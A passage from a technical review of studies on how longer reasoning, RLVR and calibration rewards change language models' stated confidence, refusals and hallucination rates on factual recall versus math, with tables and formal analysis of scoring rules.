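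The share of wrong answers changed much more than accuracy did. On SimpleQA, it rose by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b, over 15 for GPT-5 mini, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5. It fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for R1-Distill-14B.

Zhao and colleagues then looked at questions that a model answered wrongly at one effort level but not at another. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had declined at lower effort. Of the wrong answers that disappeared, 93.1% became refusals for Grok-3 mini and 88.8% for R1-Distill-14B. They conclude that longer reasoning mostly changes how willing a model is to answer.

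These percentages would be high for any model that knows few of the answers, because a new wrong answer can only replace a refusal or a right answer, and such a model has few right answers to lose. A rise in wrong answers with flat accuracy is stronger evidence. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b answered many more SimpleQA questions without a consistent gain in right answers, even though the prompt told it to answer only when sure. Extra reasoning doesn't always make the model guess more, though. In Jung and Gonen's test with invented terms, it made up less at medium effort than at low effort.

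Grok-3 mini's extra refusals don't establish self-knowledge either. If most of its answers were already wrong, refusing questions at random would also have removed mostly wrong answers.

### Talking itself into an answer

Zhao and colleagues see signs of confirmation bias in the reasoning traces of gpt-oss-20b. In one example, the model was asked what year a researcher received recognition from AAAI, an AI society. At low effort, it considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort, it suggested "maybe in 2005", made up supporting details, became "fairly sure" and wrongly answered 2005.

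They also report that wrong final answers first appear proportionally earlier in the trace at high effort. On SimpleQA, the first mention came 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. Because the high-effort traces were more than eight times longer, the first mention probably came after about three times as much text, but a larger share of the reasoning followed it. gpt-oss-20b used some of that later reasoning to defend its guess, whereas R1-Distill-32B used it to consider Pericles in the question about Athens. Whether longer reasoning improves a model's confidence on facts may depend largely on whether the model defends its first guess or considers other answers.

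Thinking can't supply a fact that the model never stored, and Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical account of this. Let $A$ be the correct answer to a prompt $c$, $\hat{p}$ the trained model and $\hat{R}$ its final response. Without search, the response can depend on the correct answer only through what the model learned in training. Therefore

$$I(A; \hat{R} \mid c) \le I(A; \hat{p} \mid c),$$

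where the mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If $m$ answers are equally likely beforehand, Fano's inequality turns this into a minimum error rate:

$$P(\hat{R} \ne A \mid c) \ge 1 - \frac{I(A; \hat{p} \mid c) + \log 2}{\log m}$$

For a birthday, $m$ is 365. If the model stored nothing about it, $I$ is zero, and the model must fail at least 88% of the time however long it reasons. The true failure rate is higher, since a guess is right only 1 time in 365.

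This limits accuracy but not necessarily calibration, since a model that has stored nothing about a birthday can still decline to answer or state a confidence near zero. The result helps explain why accuracy stays flat, but not why some models guess more. Zhao and colleagues treat the change in willingness to answer as an observation that their theory doesn't predict.

Their experiment with a search tool supports this explanation. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers, when GPT-5 mini could search, its accuracy rose from 41.2% to 53.0% with more reasoning, and its share of wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times more reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by over 10 percentage points.

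### Before and after answering

Another way to hold the weights fixed is to ask a model for its confidence both before and after it answers. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, point out that these two numbers estimate different things. Before it starts, the model has only the prompt $x$. Afterwards it also has its trace $z$ and its answer $\hat{y}$:

$$p_{\text{before}} = P(\text{correct} \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(\text{correct} \mid x, z, \hat{y})$$

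Suppose a model gets a question right in 4 of 16 attempts. Before answering, its ideal confidence is 25% every time. After answering, its ideal confidence is 100% for the 4 right answers and 0% for the 12 wrong ones, if it can tell them apart. On a math problem, it may be able to tell by checking its answer. On a recall question, it may have produced several different dates and have no way to choose between them, so its confidence should stay near 25%. If it gives the same date every time, its success rate is either 0% or 100%, and a model with good self-knowledge could have known which before it answered. In both recall cases, the model learns less about whether it is right by answering than it does in math.

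*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports a finding that fits this reasoning. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to estimate whether a factual answer was right as the model gave it. The probe was well calibrated even though the model's stated confidence was too high. But among several answers to the same question, the probe only weakly ranked right ones above wrong ones. It seems to have measured mainly how likely the model was to know the answer at all.

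*Beyond Calibration* compares the two kinds of confidence directly. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 750 TriviaQA questions, 500 math problems and 400 logic puzzles. They also answered 201 Marathi questions about local events, and native speakers wrote these questions using regional news. Outputs were limited to 450 tokens, so the results apply to short reasoning. The first figure in each cell is the one from before answering.

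| Model | Questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | TriviaQA | 0.195, 0.194 | 0.567, 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Math | 0.381, 0.315 | 0.719, 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.483, 0.286 | 0.679, 0.690 |
| GPT-5.4 | Local events | 0.421, 0.287 | 0.521, 0.579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | TriviaQA | 0.071, 0.077 | 0.656, 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Math | 0.188, 0.108 | 0.500, 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.341, 0.472 | 0.767, 0.695 |
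| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Local events | 0.378, 0.255 | 0.558, 0.616 |

The clearest gain is Claude's on math, where its confidence was no better than chance before it answered and fairly informative afterwards. On TriviaQA, ECE hardly moved, and the small gains in AUROC are within the margin of error. Answering may still help a model judge its recall, because ECE on local events, which also test recall, fell by 0.12 to 0.13 in both models. The small change on TriviaQA may have more to do with the questions being easy and familiar.

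In a sample of 200 wrong responses from this study, average confidence was highest for those with invented facts, at 84% before answering and still 76% afterwards.

Claude's result on logic is doubtful. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026), by the same researcher, gives matching figures for these two models in almost every other case, but there Claude's ECE on logic improves from 0.34 to 0.27 instead of worsening to 0.472. GPT-5.4's figure before answering also differs (0.38 against 0.483). That paper describes a wider set of logic questions, which could explain a difference, but then it would be surprising that the remaining logic figures match. Claude's AUROC falls from 0.77 to 0.70 in both papers, so the evidence that its ranking got worse is at least consistent.

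Kale also tested five open instruct models with up to 32 billion parameters. In all five, AUROC rose after answering, by 0.04 to 0.08 on factual questions and by 0.02 to 0.04 on math. Each gain is small compared with the variation between runs, but all are in the same direction. They contradict the idea that answering improves a model's estimate of its own reliability only on problems it can work through.

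Kale also trained predictors to estimate, from a model's activations before it answered, how reliable the finished answer would be. The predictors carried over to new datasets within the same domain, and did so best within factual recall. Across domains, for example from facts to math, they didn't consistently improve on ordinary probes. This suggests that these models don't encode their chance of success in the same way for math and for facts, or at least not in a form that a simple predictor can use.

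### The first stretch of reasoning and the rest

The favorable results and those of Zhao and colleagues conflict less than they seem. Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved when they went from little or no thinking to some. Zhao and colleagues mostly increased the amount of thinking in models that were already doing it, and they note that turning thinking on can still help. The first stretch of reasoning may bring up most of the evidence a model has about its own memory.

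The evidence suggests that first stretch of reasoning modestly improves discrimination. AUROC rose by 0.04 on SimpleQA and by 0.07 to 0.11 on easier questions. None of these studies measured AUROC on facts at several effort levels, so it isn't known whether the benefit keeps growing. The level of confidence is less predictable, tending to fall when the trace contains doubts and alternatives but sometimes rising when it gives reasons for the model's first guess.

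Changing how a model reasons can make it more or less willing to answer, and that willingness may be closely tied to its level of confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested four reasoning models, including gpt-oss-120b, on SimpleQA and three difficult exam sets. The models' stated confidence was more closely related to whether they committed to an answer than to whether the answer was right. If this holds generally, reasoning that leads a model to answer would also raise its stated confidence. The studies above can't confirm this, because Zhao and colleagues didn't ask for confidence and Yoon and colleagues required an answer to every question.

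Outside factual recall, thinking can also make one model abstain more and another abstain less. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tests models on questions about videos, including some that the videos don't answer. Turning thinking on raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's abstention rate on these unanswerable questions by 4 to 13 percentage points. Under the standard prompt, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL abstained less than the instruct version, which is a separate model. The paper concludes that the benefit of reasoning varies with how developers trained the model to reason.

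## What training on correctness alone does to confidence and refusals

The reward in RLVR depends only on whether the final answer is right, so "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) shows that this kind of scoring always favors a guess over a refusal.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

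$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0 = p,$$

and its expected score for declining is 0. Answering is better whenever $p$ is above zero, even if the model is picking a birthday at random from 365 dates.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points and declining still earns 0, answering pays only when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p > t.$$

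For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$. A model that is 80% sure can expect $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points and should answer. A model that is 60% sure can expect $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points and should decline. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MATH, grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under this grading, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions, so that a model can adjust to them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes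 hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, is a later version of the argument.

OpenAI's summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. A benchmark affects a model only if developers choose training methods that raise the model's score on it. In RLVR the link is direct, because the score is the training signal. Wu and colleagues make this point about rewards of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If a refusal also gets −1, guessing has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the model's chance of being right, $p$, is above zero. If a refusal got 0, this would be true only when $p$ is above 50%.

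However, RLVR directly discourages refusals only on questions the model can sometimes get right. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind R1-Zero, scores each answer against the average for its group. If 4 of 16 answers are right, a refusal gets the same negative score as a wrong answer. If none is right, no answer differs from the average, so the update doesn't discourage refusing. If a model trained on math stops declining obscure factual questions, the habit of answering must have carried over.

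Reasoning SFT can also teach a model to answer instead of refusing, even without any reward. If developers keep only traces that end in a right answer, the training set contains no refusals to imitate. This would explain why distilled models in the study by Zeng and colleagues left so few factual questions unattempted. Later reinforcement learning hardly changed those counts, but they were already too low to fall much further.

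Adding the penalty to the reward doesn't guarantee that a model learns to decline at the right moments, even though doing so is the best policy under that reward. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on math with GRPO, drawing a random threshold $t$ for each training example, stating it in the prompt and deducting $t/(1-t)$ for errors. On AIME 2024, the trained model's refusal rate hardly depended on the threshold in the prompt. It declined too often even at $t = 0$, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and was often less accurate than a model trained with the ordinary reward. Wu and colleagues attribute these results to the noise that random thresholds add to training.

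### A habit that costs more on obscure facts

The harm from always answering depends on how often the model is right. Wang and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with RLVR on DeepScaleR, a collection of math problems. The original model solved 61% of the held-out DeepScaleR problems, and the trained model solved 70%. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects, both models got about 21% right.

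If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the original model scores 22 points per 100 math problems by always answering, and the trained model scores 40. On PopQA, both models lose nearly 60 points per 100 questions by always answering, while declining every question would score zero. If a wrong answer loses three points instead, always answering loses points on math too, but the trained model loses only about 19 per 100 math problems, compared with about 215 per 100 PopQA questions.

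This drawback rarely shows up in math training. In some of their other runs, Wang and colleagues discarded any group of answers that were all right or all wrong, so only problems the model could sometimes solve contributed to updates. A model may have no chance of correctly recalling a fact it never stored. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

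Pretraining makes errors hard to avoid on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem applies only to base models, because later training could teach a model to avoid errors by saying "I don't know" to everything it might get wrong. A reward for correctness alone doesn't encourage this.

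### Confidence during reinforcement learning

Pretraining favors calibration, at least in the probabilities a model assigns to text. If a base model gave too much probability to the outputs it considers likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its training loss. A reward for right answers doesn't correct overconfidence in this way. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, before the term RLVR existed.

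Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked confidence during RLVR. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, with thinking mode off, and tested it on AIME 2024 with eight attempts per problem. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model ended up almost equally confident in all its answers.

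Overconfidence, measured by positive calibration error (ECE restricted to bins where confidence exceeds accuracy), rose from 0.312 to 0.362. If the model was overconfident in nearly every bin, confidence rose by about 10 points while accuracy rose by about 5. It is unclear from the description of the experiment whether confidence was stated by the model or taken from token probabilities, so the result may not apply to the numbers a user would see.

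Ma and colleagues give two mathematical reasons for the growth in confidence. The first is that a model that maximizes accuracy ends up putting all its probability on a single correct response. However, a model that splits its probability among several correct responses also earns the maximum reward.

Their second argument is more useful. Let $R$ be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\phi$ be the confidence attached to the response. In an idealized training step toward higher accuracy, average confidence changes in proportion to

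$$\text{Cov}(R, \phi) = a(1-a)\,\bigl(\bar\phi_{\text{right}} - \bar\phi_{\text{wrong}}\bigr),$$

where $a$ is accuracy and the bars denote averages over right and wrong responses. If right responses tend to carry higher confidence, reinforcing them raises average confidence, even though the reward takes no account of confidence.

But the same step raises accuracy in proportion to $a(1-a)$. If right answers average 95% confidence and wrong ones 85%, confidence rises by only a tenth of a point for each point of accuracy. Overconfidence should therefore shrink on the questions used in training, but it can grow on other questions if the higher confidence carries over to them without the higher accuracy. Obscure facts are a clear example, because a model can't learn a missing date by practicing math.

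### The same model before and after RLVR

Wang and colleagues' RLVR run provides a test of this on factual questions. Their starting model already had reasoning training, so the comparison measures the effect of further RLVR on math. They tested it on eight math sets and eight others, including the factual question sets TriviaQA, PopQA and WebQuestions. The table also includes a model they fine-tuned to state its confidence more accurately, using a method they call CalibSFT. As before, average confidence can be at most accuracy plus ECE.

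| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, average | Starting model | 59.3% | 0.344 | 94% | 0.719 |
| Math, average | RLVR | 64.2% | 0.315 | 96% | 0.732 |
| Math, average | CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.142 | 73% | 0.799 |
| TriviaQA | Starting model | 55.2% | 0.369 | 92% | 0.758 |
| TriviaQA | RLVR | 55.0% | 0.414 | 96% | 0.760 |
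| TriviaQA | CalibSFT | 55.5% | 0.152 | 71% | 0.641 |
| PopQA | Starting model | 20.9% | 0.641 | 85% | 0.749 |
| PopQA | RLVR | 21.4% | 0.720 | 93% | 0.728 |
| PopQA | CalibSFT | 21.1% | 0.257 | 47% | 0.643 |
| WebQuestions | Starting model | 21.9% | 0.718 | 94% | 0.671 |
| WebQuestions | RLVR | 26.0% | 0.704 | 96% | 0.658 |
| WebQuestions | CalibSFT | 23.1% | 0.301 | 53% | 0.595 |

RLVR seems to have raised stated confidence on all four sets of questions, by about 2 points on math and 3 to 8 points on facts. On math, accuracy rose by more than confidence, so ECE fell. On TriviaQA and PopQA, accuracy barely changed, so the higher confidence increased ECE. WebQuestions fits the same pattern, since accuracy rose by 4 points and ECE fell slightly. On NQOpen, a version of Natural Questions, the Brier score worsened from 0.660 to 0.689 even though accuracy rose by 3 points.

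On factual questions, RLVR hardly changed how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC moved by about 2 points at most, and each result comes from a single training run. Averaged over all eight non-math sets, ECE rose from 0.469 to 0.515, which makes RLVR look more harmful. But about two thirds of that rise comes from LiveBench's reasoning tasks, which don't test factual recall and where accuracy fell from 53% to 29%.

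RLVR had little room to raise confidence further because it started so high. When Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses to each training problem from Qwen3-8B and two other models, fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and wrong answers also clustered near the top. They call this starting distribution the model's confidence prior. It matters even for rewards that do score confidence, because reinforcement learning gives feedback only on values the model produces. If the model states confidence $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the update to that value's score is

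$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating $c_i$ and $J$ is the average reward. Even if 20% would be the best confidence for a question, a model that almost never says 20% gets almost no push toward it.

CalibSFT is meant to widen the prior before any such training. Wang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each math problem and replaced the confidence in each response with a target halfway between the model's success rate on the problem and the correctness of that response (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solved a problem in 20 of 50 attempts, the target was 0.7 for right responses and 0.2 for wrong ones. They then picked equal numbers of examples for each target value and fine-tuned the model on them. The model learned the reasoning only from right responses but learned the confidence from all of them.

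Calibration improved on both math and facts, but discrimination improved only on math. Across the eight non-math sets, ECE fell from 0.469 to 0.255 while AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612, with AUROC drops of more than 0.10 on both TriviaQA and PopQA. The fine-tuned model was much less overconfident about facts, but its confidence became a worse guide to which facts it had right. On NQOpen, its Brier score improved from 0.660 to 0.257, though it would have scored better, at 0.169, by always giving its overall accuracy of 22% as its confidence.

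Lower confidence clearly carried over from math to facts, but the model's confidence scores did not get better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in AUROC to the limited generalization of supervised training. Adding rewards that score confidence mostly reversed the drop.

### Three training routes and factual accuracy

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* covers more models but controls for fewer variables. It sorts released reasoning models by whether developers used supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both, and compares each with a non-reasoning model. Each cell below lists the comparison model's accuracy first, then the reasoning model's.

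| Training route | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and RL | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8%, 28.5% | 76.8%, 79.0% |
| SFT and RL | Qwen3-32B | 5.8%, 6.7% | 61.1%, 65.1% |
| SFT and RL | GLM-Z1-9B | 3.5%, 4.5% | 48.2%, 50.6% |
| SFT and RL | GLM-Z1-32B | 8.4%, 9.0% | 68.1%, 70.8% |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9%, 1.8% | 45.4%, 15.5% |
| RL only | DeepMath-Zero (7B) | 5.3%, 5.9% | 54.5%, 34.4% |
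| RL only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7%, 5.9% | 64.1%, 58.5% |
| SFT only | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1%, 5.2% | 64.3%, 58.6% |
| SFT only | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7%, 7.4% | 64.1%, 63.0% |
| SFT only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2%, 3.9% | 63.2%, 47.2% |
| SFT only | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9%, 16.9% | 74.1%, 75.2% |
| SFT only | Qwen3-14B | 7.8%, 5.2% | 60.6%, 62.3% |

All four models trained with both stages gained accuracy on both sets. The models trained with only one stage mostly lost accuracy, with large losses on TriviaQA after reinforcement learning alone. The paper treats lower accuracy as more hallucination, but accuracy doesn't measure false answers directly, because a model can also gain accuracy by guessing where it used to decline.

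The baselines also differ between routes. Qwen3-32B is compared with the same model with thinking switched off, which measures the effect of thinking rather than training. R1 and GLM-Z1-9B are compared with instruct models, while the models trained with RL alone are compared with base models, which saw three worked examples before answering. The researchers did none of the training, and note that a stricter test would control the training data and settings.

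Two kinds of failure in the reasoning traces explain part of the losses better than forgetting does. In "flaw repetition", a model keeps restating the same faulty idea, sometimes until it reaches its length limit. Asked for a line from the series *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero repeated an invented quotation and never gave an answer. In a "think-answer mismatch", the final answer differs from the one in the trace. In its trace, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B settled on Freddie Keppard as the founder of a jazz group and added that it wasn't entirely confident, but it then answered Fred Hager without expressing doubt. Forgetting is a weak explanation because DeepMath-Zero's weights moved very little from its base model's, while GLM-Z1-32B's moved almost 300 times as far on average and its accuracy rose.

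A language model judge found flaw repetition in 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers on TriviaQA and a mismatch in 4.3%. For GLM-Z1-32B, which had both training stages, the shares were 5.8% and 1.0%. For a distilled Qwen model, described as 32B in the text and 7B in the results, they were 17.9% and 1.7%. Even if DeepMath-Zero would have answered correctly every time without these failures, they explain at most about 12 of the 20 points it lost. These failures to finish or report a line of thought are also a different problem from being too sure of a wrong memory.

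*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* also measured calibration on TriviaQA, with confidence defined as the agreement among ten answers to the same question. ECE improved from 0.146 to 0.120 in GLM-Z1-32B. It worsened from 0.114 to 0.156 in DeepMath-Zero, from 0.110 to 0.183 in Qwen3-14B and from 0.112 to 0.127 in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose by less than 2 points, so its answers probably agreed with each other more often without being right much more often. DeepMath-Zero's result probably has a different cause. Its accuracy was near 34% and its ECE was 0.156, so its average agreement can't have been much above 50%, compared with up to 66% for its base model. Its agreement seems to have fallen, but by less than its accuracy.

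The paper also claims, based on a probe's accuracy, that the internal activations of models trained with a single stage lose information about the models' uncertainty. But nine of the ten probe accuracies it reports are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies, so they can't count as separate evidence.

### Why some RL-trained models look better calibrated

In the comparisons of released models, several models trained with reinforcement learning were better calibrated. Their higher accuracy explains part of the difference. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, higher accuracy also lowered ECE on math, while stated confidence rose.

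Accuracy can't explain the result for Skywork, whose stated confidence on AIME must have dropped after reinforcement learning on math. The starting model may matter. Skywork began as a distilled model that already wrote long traces full of alternatives and second thoughts, which tend to lower stated confidence, and reinforcement learning could strengthen this habit. Ma and colleagues trained a model with thinking off, so it had much less of this habit to strengthen. But Wang and colleagues' model did reason before answering, and its confidence still rose, so a long trace isn't enough to prevent the increase.

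The studies also don't all measure the same thing. Agreement between answers can fall while ECE rises, as probably happened in DeepMath-Zero, and neither measures the confidence the model would state if asked. GLM-Z1-32B's result is more convincing because it improved on TriviaQA by both agreement and stated confidence, but its developers used supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1's final round of reinforcement learning included reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, so its lower confidence on facts isn't a result of training on correctness alone.

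The before-and-after experiments of Ma and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues are better evidence about the effect of the reward itself, and confidence rose in both. However, both trained only Qwen3-8B, and only on the DeepScaleR math problems. Skywork's lower confidence is a reason not to assume that every model would respond the same way.

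## Training confidence on math and testing it on facts

A reward for correctness alone does not favor low stated confidence when a model is probably wrong. Researchers can change that by making the reward also depend on stated confidence. If they train a model this way only on math and then test it on factual questions, any improvement in its calibration on facts has carried over from the math training. This is the most direct test of transfer, and it mostly avoids the accuracy problem in comparisons of released models, because math training changes a model's accuracy on facts by only a few points.

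### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues introduced the most common reward in these experiments, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026). The model gives an answer and a confidence $c$. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, it earns

$$R = z - (c - z)^2.$$

A right answer at 100% confidence earns 1 point, a wrong answer at 100% loses 1 point, and any answer at 0% confidence earns nothing. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

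$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The stated confidence affects only the last term, which is zero when $c = p$, so the model earns the most on average by stating the true probability. At $p = 0.7$, it earns an average of 0.49 by stating 70%, 0.45 by stating 90% and 0.40 by stating 100%. The $p^2$ term rewards finding an answer that is more likely to be right. On a factual question with a 6% chance of a right answer, stating 90% instead of 6% would lower the average reward by 0.71, but a model trained only on math never receives that penalty.

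Wu and colleagues reached the same reward by a different route. Their first method, which put a random confidence threshold $t$ in each prompt, had failed. They then had the model state its confidence and averaged the reward over all thresholds, treating the model as declining to answer whenever $c < t$. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer −1 and a refusal $2t - 1$, which keeps the best choice at each threshold the same as before. If all thresholds are equally likely, the average is

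$$\int_0^c (2z-1)\,dt + \int_c^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2cz - c^2,$$

and this equals the RLCR reward because $z^2 = z$. A model that earns the most under this reward can therefore serve users with any tolerance for error, since each user can choose their own cutoff.

### One small model on two tests

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the DAPO-Math-17k collection of math problems. They tested it on BeyondAIME and, without further training, on SimpleQA. They also trained a model on correctness alone and read its confidence from the critic, a network trained alongside the model to predict its reward.

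| Test | Training on math | Accuracy | smECE | AUROC | Brier score | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME | None | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 | 0.599 | 92% |
| BeyondAIME | Correctness, stated confidence | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 | 0.518 | 92% |
| BeyondAIME | Confidence reward | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 | 0.161 | 57% |
| BeyondAIME | Correctness, critic | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 | 0.141 | 45% |
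| SimpleQA | None | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 | 0.762 | 88% |
| SimpleQA | Confidence reward | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 | 0.341 | 52% |
| SimpleQA | Correctness, critic | 3.1% | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.525 | 70% |

On math, the correctness reward lowered smECE by about as much as it raised accuracy, so stated confidence probably stayed the same. The confidence reward lowered stated confidence by about 35 points on math and about 37 points on SimpleQA.

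That was much too little for SimpleQA, where the trained model's average confidence was about 50% although it got only 6% of the questions right. On BeyondAIME, where it got 40% right, its average confidence was at most 57%. The model had become less confident in general but hardly adjusted for how much worse it was at recalling facts.

Wu and colleagues conclude that they trained a transferable "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on factual knowledge. They also argue that judging one's own answers is hardest when accuracy is near 50% and fairly easy for a very weak model. By that argument, this model should have found it easy to judge its answers on SimpleQA. Stating 6% confidence every time would have given it a Brier score of 0.055, but it scored 0.341.

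They support the claim by saying that the model's calibration error is on par with that of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4. It matches Gemini's, which is a low standard because Gemini was close to fully confident in every answer, but it is clearly higher than Grok-4's.

The improvement still matters in practice. Wu and colleagues' figures imply that if a user hid every answer with a confidence below 50%, the original model would show a wrong answer on 80% to 86% of SimpleQA questions, and the trained model on 40% to 46%.

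The rise in AUROC is better evidence for a general skill, because a uniform drop in confidence can't produce it. AUROC rose by 0.14 on SimpleQA, about three quarters of the gain on BeyondAIME. If Wu and colleagues used all 4,326 questions, the standard error is about 0.02, so the gain isn't noise. But the original model gave high confidence to most answers, and many of the scores were probably tied. Training that spreads out the scores could expose differences the model already represented, such as which topics are obscure, without making it better at telling which particular facts it recalls correctly. Wu and colleagues also don't report the stated confidence of the correctness-only model on SimpleQA, so some of the gain could come from math training in general.

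According to Wu and colleagues, the critic carried over less well than stated confidence. Its smECE on SimpleQA was higher (worse), but its AUROC was slightly higher (better), though the difference in AUROC is within sampling error. The critic was judging answers from a different model, which got only half as many questions right as the original.

### Training in both directions

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, also trained a model on facts and tested it on math. They used RLCR to train Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 math problems, and Qwen3-4B on 10,000 factual questions. Half of the factual questions came from TriviaQA and half from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They kept thinking mode off throughout.

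Each row below averages five test sets. The math sets are MATH500, AMC (the American Mathematics Competitions) and AIME from 2024, 2025 and 2026. The factual sets are SimpleQA Verified, Chinese SimpleQA, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Nothing further | Math | 38% | 97% | 0.579 | 0.665 |
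| Qwen3-4B | Math | Math | 49% | 63% | 0.248 | 0.865 |
| Qwen3-4B | Facts | Math | 40% | 58% | 0.232 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3-4B | Nothing further | Facts | 9% | 94% | 0.842 | 0.641 |
| Qwen3-4B | Math | Facts | 11% | 71% | 0.597 | 0.718 |
| Qwen3-8B | Nothing further | Math | 40% | 98% | 0.580 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-8B | Math | Math | 52% | 57% | 0.106 | 0.921 |
| Qwen3-8B | Nothing further | Facts | 13% | 97% | 0.826 | 0.585 |
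| Qwen3-8B | Math | Facts | 15% | 82% | 0.674 | 0.662 |

The 8B model shows the contrast most clearly. Its ECE fell from 0.753 to 0.100 on AIME 2024 but only from 0.906 to 0.768 on SimpleQA. On math, it had learned to adjust its confidence to difficulty. Its confidence averaged 86% on MATH500, where it got 90% right, and 44% on AIME 2024, where it got 35% right. On SimpleQA, its confidence averaged 80%, almost twice as high as on AIME 2024, but it got only 3% right.

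Training lowered the model's confidence about as much on factual questions as on easy math. Its confidence fell by 12 to 17 points on the factual sets and 13 points on MATH500, compared with 54 to 59 points on AIME. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the math-trained 8B model was asked when season 2 of the television series *Jessica Jones* came out. It worked through numbered steps, considered no other date and answered March 15, 2017, with 92% confidence. The correct date is March 8, 2018. The response looks like a short, clean solution to an easy problem, and nothing in it gives the model a reason to lower its confidence.

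After training, the 4B model was less well calibrated than the 8B model on math but better calibrated on facts. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that better calibration on math doesn't necessarily mean better transfer to facts.

Training on facts worked surprisingly well for math. The fact-trained 4B model had about the same average ECE on math as the math-trained one, and a slightly lower ECE on AMC (0.103 against 0.131). Its AUROC on math rose about two thirds as much as the math-trained model's, although its math accuracy barely improved. The original model evidently had information about which of its math answers were right that its stated confidence didn't reflect, and training on facts taught it to use more of that information. These figures are evidence of poor transfer only from math to facts, although Zhang and colleagues write that calibration transfers poorly in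 both directions.

But the two directions aren't equally hard, because the models get far fewer factual questions right. If the math-trained 4B model had stated the same average confidence on facts as on math (63%), its ECE on facts would still have been about 0.52. Lower accuracy therefore accounts for most of the difference between its math and factual ECE. For the 8B model, lower accuracy accounts for a little over half of the difference, and the rest comes from the model stating higher confidence on facts than on math.

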